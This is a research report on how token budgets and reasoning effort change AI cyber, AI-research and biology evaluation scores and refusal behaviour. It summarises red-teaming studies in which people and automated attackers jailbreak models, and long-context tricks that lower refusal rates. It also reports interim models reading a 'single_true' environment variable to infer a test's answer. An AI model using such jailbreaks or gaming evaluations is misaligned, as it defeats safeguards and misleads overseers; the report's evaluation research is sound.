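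Extra spending may help attack more than defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, an offensive benchmark, with BOTS v1, a defensive one based on the work of a security operations centre. Success on Cybench rose as agents spent more money and used more tokens. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a relatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. The comparison covers only these two benchmarks. It also rescored finished runs as if each had stopped at $0.80, and an agent that knew about the limit might have spent more carefully.

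### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete run. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

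AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish the second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who capped the budget at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions, even for the model that completed it in six of ten attempts with a larger budget. The average number of completed steps is a better early warning at small budgets, because it rises well before the first full success.

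Some of the curves flatten. In the first evaluation, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues classify the newer version's curve as flat before that point, with an average that was high but short of full completion. The curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flattened, probably because the model could not get past the early stages. The other three models were still improving at the cap.

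The range is easier to attack than a real company's network, partly because it has no active defenders and AISI did not penalise actions that would set off a security alert. A model can therefore use tens of millions of tokens on failed attempts without consequences. Against a monitored network, some of those failures would expose the attack, so a large budget might help less. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

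### The 80 per cent time horizon

A time horizon turns a set of scores into a length of human working time. AISI assigns each narrow task the time an expert would need, based on timed human attempts for over a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve for the chance that a model succeeds at tasks of each length. In its usual form, such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t)))

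where t is the human time, a reflects the model's general ability and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent time horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 0.8:

t₈₀ = e^((a − ln 4)/b)

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task, the answer was 16 minutes.

A success counts only if the model reaches it within the budget. A higher budget therefore turns some failures into successes, mostly on long tasks, and moves the 80 per cent point towards longer tasks. AISI gives horizons at two budgets for the current frontier (the best models available) and for one recent model. The last two columns of the table are calculated from AISI's rounded figures.

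| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Implied exponent | Extra tokens for a tenfold horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 0.65 | 35 times |
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 0.60 | 47 times |

The exponent comes from assuming that the horizon H grows as a power of the budget B:

H ∝ B^β, so β = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

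For frontier models, using 20 times as many tokens increased the time horizon by a factor of 7. At this scaling exponent of 0.65, a tenfold increase in the horizon requires a token budget 10^(1/0.65), or about 35, times as large.

This is a rough guide because it rests on two points and the upper one is uncertain. The longest task in the suite used in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Increasing the horizon tenfold would take about 73 times as many tokens if the true horizon at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, but only 20 times as many if it were 20 hours.

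The lower figure, a frontier horizon of two hours, is also hard to reconcile with results on the six longest tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. These results could still fit a two-hour horizon if the models failed at some shorter tasks, or if the fitted trend lags behind the newest models. AISI says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

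The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be, even when the models and tasks are the same. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both estimates used 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, a trend 60 per cent steeper would double it about every 2.9 months, which is a 17-fold rise in a year instead of a sixfold one.

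AISI keeps the small cap for its long-run series so that old and new models can be compared. Without a cap, success rates on the suite are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking progress, but the resulting numbers don't measure the most that current models can do.

### How many tokens an hour of human work takes

AISI also measured how the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time a human needs to do it. For each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it found the fewest tokens any model used to complete it. The tokens needed rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. Read literally, this means a task ten times as long needs only 5 to 10 times the tokens, far fewer than the 35 times implied by the horizons.

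AISI's own illustration suggests a steeper relationship. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. A thousandfold rise in tokens for 60 times the human time implies an exponent of about 1.7. These are rough orders of magnitude, but even the smallest increase consistent with "thousands" and "millions" gives an exponent above 1. The discrepancy may arise because the published exponent describes human time as a power of tokens. A task ten times as long would then need between 10 and 27 times the tokens. AISI had not yet published its detailed analysis when it released these figures.

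Some of the gap is real, though, because the two calculations measure different things. One takes the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The other uses an 80 per cent horizon, which requires one model to succeed reliably and so needs enough tokens for the unlucky runs too. On long tasks, the successful run with the fewest tokens also tends to come from a recent, efficient model, since older ones never solved them. That probably makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they would for any single model.

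An evaluator who uses 50 million tokens today and wants to test tasks ten times as long should plan for between 250 million and 1.75 billion. MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, already uses budgets of that size. One recent model used up to a billion tokens in this test on work that would take an engineer weeks.

### Why long tasks gain most

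A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it has more than enough for a one-hour task but runs out halfway through a five-hour task, however capable it is. The short task's result is fair, but the evaluator records a failure on the long one, so the errors are concentrated in the tasks where success would indicate the most danger.

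Long tasks also offer more opportunities to recover from mistakes. In a 32-step attack such as The Last Ones, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has about a 19 per cent chance of finishing (0.95^32) if one mistake ends the run. If it can notice each failure and retry the step once, its chance of success rises to 99.75 per cent on each step and about 92 per cent for the whole attack. On a single-step task, the same retry would raise success only from 95 to 99.75 per cent.

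The calculation assumes that failures are visible, reversible and independent of each other. Cyber tasks often meet the first two conditions, because the program's response shows whether an attempt worked and the evaluator's test machine takes no countermeasures. This fits AISI's finding that gains are strongest in code, cyber and mathematics. Even in these domains, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

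### One model at several effort settings

AISI held effort fixed in its budget curves, and few published cyber tests vary it on a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one such test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest effort OpenAI tested.

Astra's score was already perfect at the lowest effort setting, so this result cannot show how much higher effort helps. The score also combines five attempts at each vulnerability. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the material in training, because on one task it failed with the assigned vulnerability and succeeded by recalling another. The result still shows that a strong model can get a high cyber score at low effort. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting on this test, since at maximum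 effort the smaller GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7 per cent and GPT-6 Luna scored 43.4 per cent.

OpenAI reran the test with vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 31.5 per cent, GPT-6 Sol 5.5 per cent and GPT-6 Luna zero. These scores leave plenty of room for effort to make a difference, so this version would be the better one for publishing a score at every effort level.

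Low effort may also handicap newer models less because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested this for the system card with competition mathematics, allowing no reasoning text. It put Astra's 50 per cent time horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. The test did not cover hacking, but a model that can solve a problem that takes people half an hour without visible reasoning has less need of a high effort setting.

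A test's token budget can determine which of two models appears more capable. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 harder exploitation tasks, GPT-6 Sol did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at similar numbers of output tokens. But the older model used many more tokens and reached a higher maximum, 30.3 per cent against 22.1.

At the highest budgets, OpenAI's experts gave Astra its Ultra effort setting, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. They supervised the runs but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on a build of a widely used browser that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it produced one that worked on the official release. It also compromised a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Partly on this evidence, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity, the threshold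 above High. The experts did not repeat the runs at lower effort or with fewer subagents, so it is unknown how much of that compute was necessary.

In Irregular's outside tests, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. The average is closer to what a single run would achieve. Because a persistent attacker can retry, nine in ten is closer to what they could achieve. Results should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the effort level.

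### AI research with more money, time or tokens

A test of AI research has a budget for hardware and time as well as for the model's tokens, because the model has to run experiments. OpenAI sets fixed limits on hardware and time in its tests of AI self-improvement. In one test, the agent gets a single H100, a data-centre chip, to speed up the training of a small language model. In another, it gets one H100 for five hours, half the time the original benchmark allowed, to improve an existing model. Scores on these two tests could change with the hardware limit even if reasoning effort stayed the same. A third test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Astra scored 78 per cent on it, or 32 bugs, which is below the level that OpenAI associates with High.

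Of the fields in which AISI has varied the token budget, software engineering is the closest to AI research. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 per cent. McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains on these benchmarks, but they started from the larger budgets that evaluators already use.

Induction Labs' FrontierML has 21 long tasks in six areas and gives each agent 12 hours and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for computing and data, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.4 at $10, 52.4 at $50 and 58.8 at $200. It gained about 3 points per doubling of the budget across both increases, which resembles the steady gain per doubling in AISI's cyber tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose only from 25.5 at $10 to 29.6 at $200, or about 1 point per doubling.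 The gap between the two models grew from 20 to 29 points, so testing only at $10 would have understated the gap at larger budgets.

Running time has a similar effect in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a leaderboard on which agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 at high effort had a record of 3,010 and Claude Opus 5 at max effort had 3,045, where lower is better. With more time they reached 2,726 and 2,920. By the leaderboard's measure, Fable 5 went from about 41 to 82 per cent of the possible improvement, and Opus 5 from about 36 to 54 per cent. A one-day test would have made the two models look nearly equal. Muse Spark 1.1 gained little from more time, improving only from 3,240 after the first day to 3,232 after 3.7 days at max effort. The agents used different scaffolds and ran for different lengths of time, so the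 leaderboard cannot isolate the effect of any one setting.

Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* also finds that different models do best at different points in a long run, so a single ranking of models for AI research is incomplete without the length of time they worked.

The same is true when people work with the models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Comparing only final scores would not have revealed this 1.8-fold difference in speed.

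Long research runs can also waste tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a system that restarts an agent in the same conversation where it had decided to stop, so much of the additional computation just repeats that decision. Agents working in parallel sometimes did the same work even after one of them had posted a note claiming it. The paper recommends measuring these runs in total input and output tokens, because a group of agents can use far more computation than one agent in the same time.

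Larger budgets seem to help least when research calls for judgement and nobody can check the answer quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

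Epoch AI found a similar limit when it tested whether models can invent a new training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the agents' best ideas with a technique from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on computing for experiments, many times the largest FrontierML wallet, and achieved at most 15 per cent of the technique's improvement. In this test, a large experimental budget did not make up for the lack of a good idea, but the test covered only one invention, so it doesn't establish how agents would do on others.

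## Results of biology and chemistry tests with more and less reasoning

Unlike cyber tests, most biology and chemistry tests give the model no feedback on its answers, so more reasoning can only help it make better use of its existing knowledge. The few published comparisons of the same model with more and less compute show gains of about seven points on some of these tests and almost none on others.

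### What the tests ask

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company suspects that practical laboratory skill is one of the main things novices lack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes four sets of questions that test whether a model could supply it.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* says the answers are not supposed to be on the internet, and that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions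 in their own specialities.

This all-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences in accuracy on individual statements. If a question has six statements and the model judges each correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others, its expected score is *r*⁶. The experts' score of 22.1 per cent then corresponds to judging about 78 per cent of statements correctly. Increasing a model's accuracy from 91 to 94 per cent of statements would raise its expected score from about 57 to 69 per cent. A modest benefit from reasoning could therefore produce a large increase in the VCT score.

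ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions. Each presents a published laboratory procedure with a serious error, describes the failed result and asks for the fix. TroubleshootingBench has 156 similar questions about procedures that are not available online, written by scientists who have used them. The tacit-knowledge set has 60 multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn only by working in the field or trying the procedure.

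The tacit-knowledge set depends most on recall, because a model can't easily deduce what only practitioners know. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench need more inference, since the model has to work back from a failed result to its cause, but it also has to know what normally happens at each step. None of the four tests requires extended tool use.

OpenAI uses design tests, which do require tools, to check for Critical capability, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. In the protein-binding test, the model gets a computer, a browser, and five similar proteins with their predicted structures, and must identify which ones bind to a target. In the DNA-design test, it must write a sequence that certain regulatory proteins will bind strongly, and OpenAI compares the result with the output of a free design program. In a third test, the model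 gets 5,000 measurements of how well variants of a virus shell assemble, and must predict the results for about a thousand more.

SecureBio also separates knowledge tests from agentic ones. *World-Class Bio* requires written answers on subjects that only a handful of specialists know. *ABC-Bench* (2026) was a response to the many biology benchmarks that use short questions. Its tasks include designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, and the model can run code and correct its mistakes, much as in a cyber test.

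### Reasoning on and off

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared how well standard and reasoning models found and fixed faults in biological protocols. The reasoning models often did better than their standard counterparts, and two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were among the strongest models tested. But reasoning models usually also have different training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from thinking longer. All of the models are also now well out of date.

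The closest recent evidence for a single model comes from GPQA Diamond, which includes biology and chemistry questions but not practical laboratory work. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on this benchmark came between no reasoning and low effort. If the same is true of virology questions, raising effort from low to high will improve scores only slightly.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores against reasoning effort, which is the right way to report these tests, but the text of the system card gives only the best score on each test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update for ChatGPT, reports capability tests run at maximum effort to get an upper bound. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at xhigh reasoning effort. The model scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), higher than every human expert, and this figure is an upper bound like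 the others.

The next table gives the best July score for the GPT-5.6 family and OpenAI's September scores for GPT-6 Astra, in per cent. The expert mark is the 80th-percentile expert's score, except on the tacit-knowledge set, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Expert mark | GPT-5.6, best model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
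| VCT | 31 | 55.5 (Sol) | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 43.5 (Sol) | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 84.1 (Terra, refusals counted as correct) | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.0 (Sol) | 48.44 | 63.46 |

Refusals change some of these scores more than any known effect of effort does. On the tacit-knowledge set, Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so it refused about 16 questions. OpenAI counts those as correct to get an upper bound. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86 per cent. Neither method is exact, because a model can state a refusal and then give a partly correct answer, as SecureBio found GPT-5.5 sometimes did.

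Refusals complicate any comparison of effort levels. If a model refuses more often after reasoning, its raw score may fall at high effort even though it could answer more of the questions correctly. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, at every level. OpenAI did so for Astra's newer design tests but not for the four question sets.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro

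According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", so it works along several lines at once. Because the weights are the same, comparing the two isolates the effect of extra compute better than most comparisons do. But both versions reason before they answer, so the comparison measures how much extra compute helps a model that already reasons and does not cover answers given without reasoning.

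| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | below 80% | 81.67% | 80% |
| General biochemistry, four attempts | 32.32% | 39.26% | a jump of 30 points between models |
| Protein binding, pass@4 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50%, later 30% |
| DNA design, pass@1 | 13.82% | 16.5% | 80%, later 90% |

Pro's largest measured gain is 6.9 points, in biochemistry. The biochemistry questions include predicting the products of a reaction and the effect of a mutation on a protein's stability. A model can work through many such problems from general rules, so it makes sense that more compute helps.

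Pro scored 81.67 per cent on the tacit-knowledge set, answering 49 of 60 questions correctly, one more than the expert mark requires. With so few questions, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the result does not establish that Pro crossed the threshold while GPT-5.5 did not.

The difference on the DNA test could also be due to chance. On 550 tasks, the scores correspond to about 76 successes for GPT-5.5 and 91 for Pro. If the tasks are independent, the difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Pro's score is still the highest OpenAI has published on this test. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.7 per cent in July and 12.55 in August, and GPT-6 Astra scored 11.27. Even if Pro's gain is real, its score is far below the threshold.

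The protein-binding scores are more likely to reflect a problem with the test than to show that extra compute is useless. Exactly one of the five proteins binds, so picking one at random would be right 20 per cent of the time, and right at least once in four attempts 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). GPT-5.5 did far worse than that. OpenAI had not told the model how many of the proteins bind, and more reasoning could not have revealed the number. OpenAI had also chosen five proteins that standard prediction software rated as good binders. If a correct answer had to name only the one real binder, the models probably failed by naming several.

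OpenAI later found that some interim versions of its models had inferred the number from an environment variable (a setting on the test computer) whose name included "single_true". It retired the test, on which Astra's final score was 0.0 per cent. It also retired the DNA test because the answer key consisted of another model's predictions, so a higher score might mean only that a model had learned to copy the other model's mistakes. The two results best suited to showing that more compute helps little in biology therefore come from tests that OpenAI no longer trusts.

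When nobody can check the answers, parallel compute can also make wrong answers more common. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question five times and keeps the majority answer. The majority is right 84 per cent of the time if each attempt is right 70 per cent of the time, but only 16 per cent of the time if each attempt is right 30 per cent of the time. If Pro combines its attempts in a similar way, it should do better than GPT-5.5 on questions that GPT-5.5 usually gets right and worse on those that GPT-5.5 usually gets wrong.

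SecureBio's scores for an older pair of models suggest a gain on knowledge questions. On *World-Class Bio*, excluding refused questions, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2 per cent and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2 per cent, with an uncertainty of 3.8 points on Pro's score. Scores on this test also vary between reports. SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2 per cent, but its later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol put GPT-5.5 at 59.7 per cent. A seven-point gain from Pro is plausible, but one pair of scores is weak evidence for it.

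### Missing knowledge or an uninformative test?

Gains may be small because the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning. The test may also be unable to show an improvement, either because it is saturated or because the model gets no feedback to work with. The evidence suggests that the cause differs from test to test.

Saturation best explains the results on the tacit-knowledge set. The smaller Terra scored highest in the GPT-5.6 family in July, and the still smaller Luna beat Sol in August with 82.97 per cent. When small models outscore large ones, the remaining differences in scores are probably noise. OpenAI is considering retiring both this set and TroubleshootingBench. Scores on TroubleshootingBench have stalled at about 48 per cent, but a test can saturate at that level if the remaining questions are ambiguous or have faulty answer keys.

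The ProtocolQA results are harder to explain, because models stay below the expert score even though the procedures are widely published and the errors in them are serious. A failed experiment can have several plausible causes, so models may give reasonable answers that don't match the answer key. OpenAI could test this by having experts grade the answers scored as wrong without seeing the key.

Lack of feedback can't explain every result either. In the virus-shell test, the model can set aside some of the 5,000 measurements and check its predictions against them before submitting. Yet GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528, 0.529 and 0.528, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and OpenAI's threshold is 0.600. Such similar scores from three successive models suggest that the data, or the standard methods all three probably used, limit performance. More reasoning might help if it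 led a model to a better method, but these scores don't show whether it would.

There is some direct evidence that knowledge matters. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind by training GPT-5.5 further for biology (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* reports that the model scored 27.5 per cent on a medicinal-chemistry benchmark, against 25.1 for GPT-5.5, and used 7.2 per cent fewer tokens. Training on the subject raised the score without extra reasoning. However, the gain is small, and such training may teach a model better ways to reason about chemistry as well as more facts.

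An experiment could separate the explanations by running one model at several effort levels and changing one other thing at a time.

| Cause of the flat curve | Give the model reference material | Tell it whether each answer is right | Use new, harder questions with verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Scores rise at every effort level | It can rule out guesses, but gains little else | The curve stays flat |
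| No feedback | Little change | More effort starts to help | The curve stays flat |
| Saturation | Little change | Little change | More effort starts to help |

The most informative result would be if reference material raised scores a lot at low effort and xhigh effort added little more. That would mean the model had lacked information, as the programming models had before Lyu and colleagues gave them a specification. If the model still did poorly at low effort with the material but did well at high effort, its difficulty would be in using the knowledge. The same experiment would work for HealthBench, where the flat curve raises the same question.

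The experiment should include a setting with no reasoning. xAI's models would suit this, since the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip reasoning entirely and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers Thinking and Non-Thinking configurations. Models still have plenty of room to improve on OpenAI's newer design tests, which use unpublished laboratory data. On one of them, which involves predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.30, against a threshold of 0.60. A score at each effort level on that test would be more informative than another result from the tacit-knowledge set.

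### From a question score to help for a novice

Practising virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on the VCT. A model that scores more than twice as high is better at answering the questions, but its score does not show that it is twice as good at virology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

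The expert who writes a test question has also done part of the novice's work by noticing that something went wrong, selecting the relevant details and describing them accurately. A novice may not realise that an experiment has failed, or may leave out the detail that explains it. Novices also have to carry out the advice by hand, and can't easily tell a good answer from a wrong one stated confidently.

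Small gains could matter if they applied to every step of a long project. A ten-step project with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step succeeds 35 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent per step, that rises to 48 per cent. It is unknown whether more reasoning produces such a gain in the laboratory. A novice who can ask follow-up questions for weeks might get most of the same help from a fast mode with less reasoning.

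People with some training may benefit more than novices. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio found that a version of the model without refusal training gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, though the experts still had to make up for the model's poor judgement. Knowledge tests for novices would miss much of this help, because it came partly from planning and running computational work over many steps.

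*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new OpenAI test that is closer to laboratory work than a set of questions is. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over weeks of simulated work. Reasoning effort may matter more in a test like this, because the model has results to react to. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at coming up with new threats from open-ended prompts, so high scores on factual questions don't imply that it can produce dangerous ideas.

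Only trials with people directly measure how much a model helps someone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on a randomised trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks representing a standard virology workflow. One group had access to language models and the other only to the internet. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. It did not assign people to different levels of reasoning effort, so even a clear difference between the two groups would not show whether a model helps less in a fast mode than in a deliberative one. No published trial of this kind seems to have compared levels of reasoning effort.

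Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 20 per cent of novices succeeded with a fast mode and 30 per cent with a deliberative one, that comes to about 290 people per group. At 156 hours each, both groups together would spend around 90,000 hours in the laboratory. A more practical trial would use one short, harmless task, give everyone the same model and fix the effort level for each group. It should also record how many questions people ask, since those with the fast mode may make up for weaker answers by asking more often.

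## How more reasoning changes refusals and conduct

More reasoning could make a model better both at carrying out a dangerous request and at recognising that it should decline. Experiments have found that more reasoning improves refusals a lot when the harm is hard to spot, but hardly at all when the harm is obvious. It makes some models with little safety training refuse less often.

### Ability and willingness

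Suppose a model refuses a share r of harmful requests, and a is the chance that its answer is useful when it does not refuse. The chance that a harmful request gets useful help is then

H = (1 − r) × a

If more reasoning raises ability a from 40 to 60 per cent while refusals stay at 85 per cent, H rises from 6 to 9 per cent. If refusals instead rise to 90 per cent, they cancel out the gain in ability and H stays at 6 per cent. At 95 per cent refusals, H falls to 3 per cent. The formula simplifies by treating refusal and ability as independent, but a model may refuse most often on the topics where it could help most.

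Besides r and a at each effort level, evaluators need to know how the model treats harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Evaluators also need both measures when they compare effort levels, because more reasoning might make a model more cautious about all requests.

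### OpenAI's experiments of January 2025

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, January 2025) varied both how much OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack and how hard the attacker tried. The models had not been trained against these particular attacks.

When the rules were clear, reasoning usually helped. In arithmetic tasks, the success rate of attacks meant to make the model give a wrong answer usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The researchers also tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 prohibited requests, and scored each model on the worst 10 per cent of its responses to each request. That score rose almost steadily with compute.

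Forty people then tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of compute, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tested each one at the other four levels.

| | Level 1 (lowest compute) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
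| Success rate of prompts found at other levels (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, these averages would imply a success rate of about 9 per cent at the lowest reasoning level and 4 per cent at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, that difference is about two standard errors, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable. More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed, but someone willing to try a few dozen times would still probably succeed. The prompts concerned erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm, so the result may not apply to virology or hacking.

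More compute gave little protection when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts to obtain information relevant to a harmful request, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. Much of this information was dual-use, and answering a request that no longer showed harmful intent might not break OpenAI's policies. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unfamiliar case but can't make up for a vague rule.

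At low effort, a model may also resist an attack more because of its limited ability than because of its caution. With very little compute, o1-mini resisted some attacks on arithmetic that succeeded when it had slightly more. The researchers think it lacked the compute to follow the attacker's pattern.

### Harmful purposes that a model has to infer

The largest gains from effort come from requests that don't state their purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the input stated the request openly. In the others, the model had to work out the harmful purpose from the input, which in some runs also contained up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the harmful request. The safety ratio is the share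 of responses that scored below 5.

When the request was explicit, the average safety ratio fell from 100 per cent without unrelated text to 95 per cent at 64,000 tokens. When the model had to infer the purpose, it fell from 55 to 42 per cent. Fu and colleagues ran OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at all three effort levels to see whether more reasoning would help.

| Safety ratio when the model must infer the purpose (%) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
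|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, no unrelated text | 72 | 91 | 92 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12 | 40 | 63 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7 | 60 | 76 |

The safety ratio reflects both ability and willingness to help, because it counts a failed attempt to help as safe. A model too weak to work out a request's purpose would therefore score well. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers gave gpt-oss-20b harmless tasks with the same structure. It worked out the purpose of 95 to 100 per cent of them, including all of the hardest type at 64,000 tokens. Its safety ratio on harmful requests of that type and length was 40 per cent, so a model can evidently infer what someone wants and still not refuse it.

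Low effort probably produces more failed attempts than high effort. If so, the table understates how much effort improves refusals, because failed attempts raise the low-effort scores. Running the harmless tasks at every effort level would show how large this effect is.

### Why most of the gain came between low and medium effort

On short inputs, gpt-oss-120b's safety ratio rose by 19 points from low to medium effort and by one point from medium to high. The second gain was small partly because only 9 per cent of responses were still unsafe at medium effort. At 64,000 tokens there was much more room to improve, and the ratio rose by 28 points from low to medium effort and by another 23 from medium to high. The short-input results are therefore not evidence that medium effort is enough for long inputs.

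With 16,000 tokens of input, gpt-oss-20b also wrote very little reasoning at low effort, averaging 311 characters, or roughly 50 words. In those few words it had to find the relevant information, combine it, and judge the result. Medium effort added about 1,600 characters of reasoning and raised its safety score by 53 points. High effort added another 1,900 characters but raised the score by only 16 more points.

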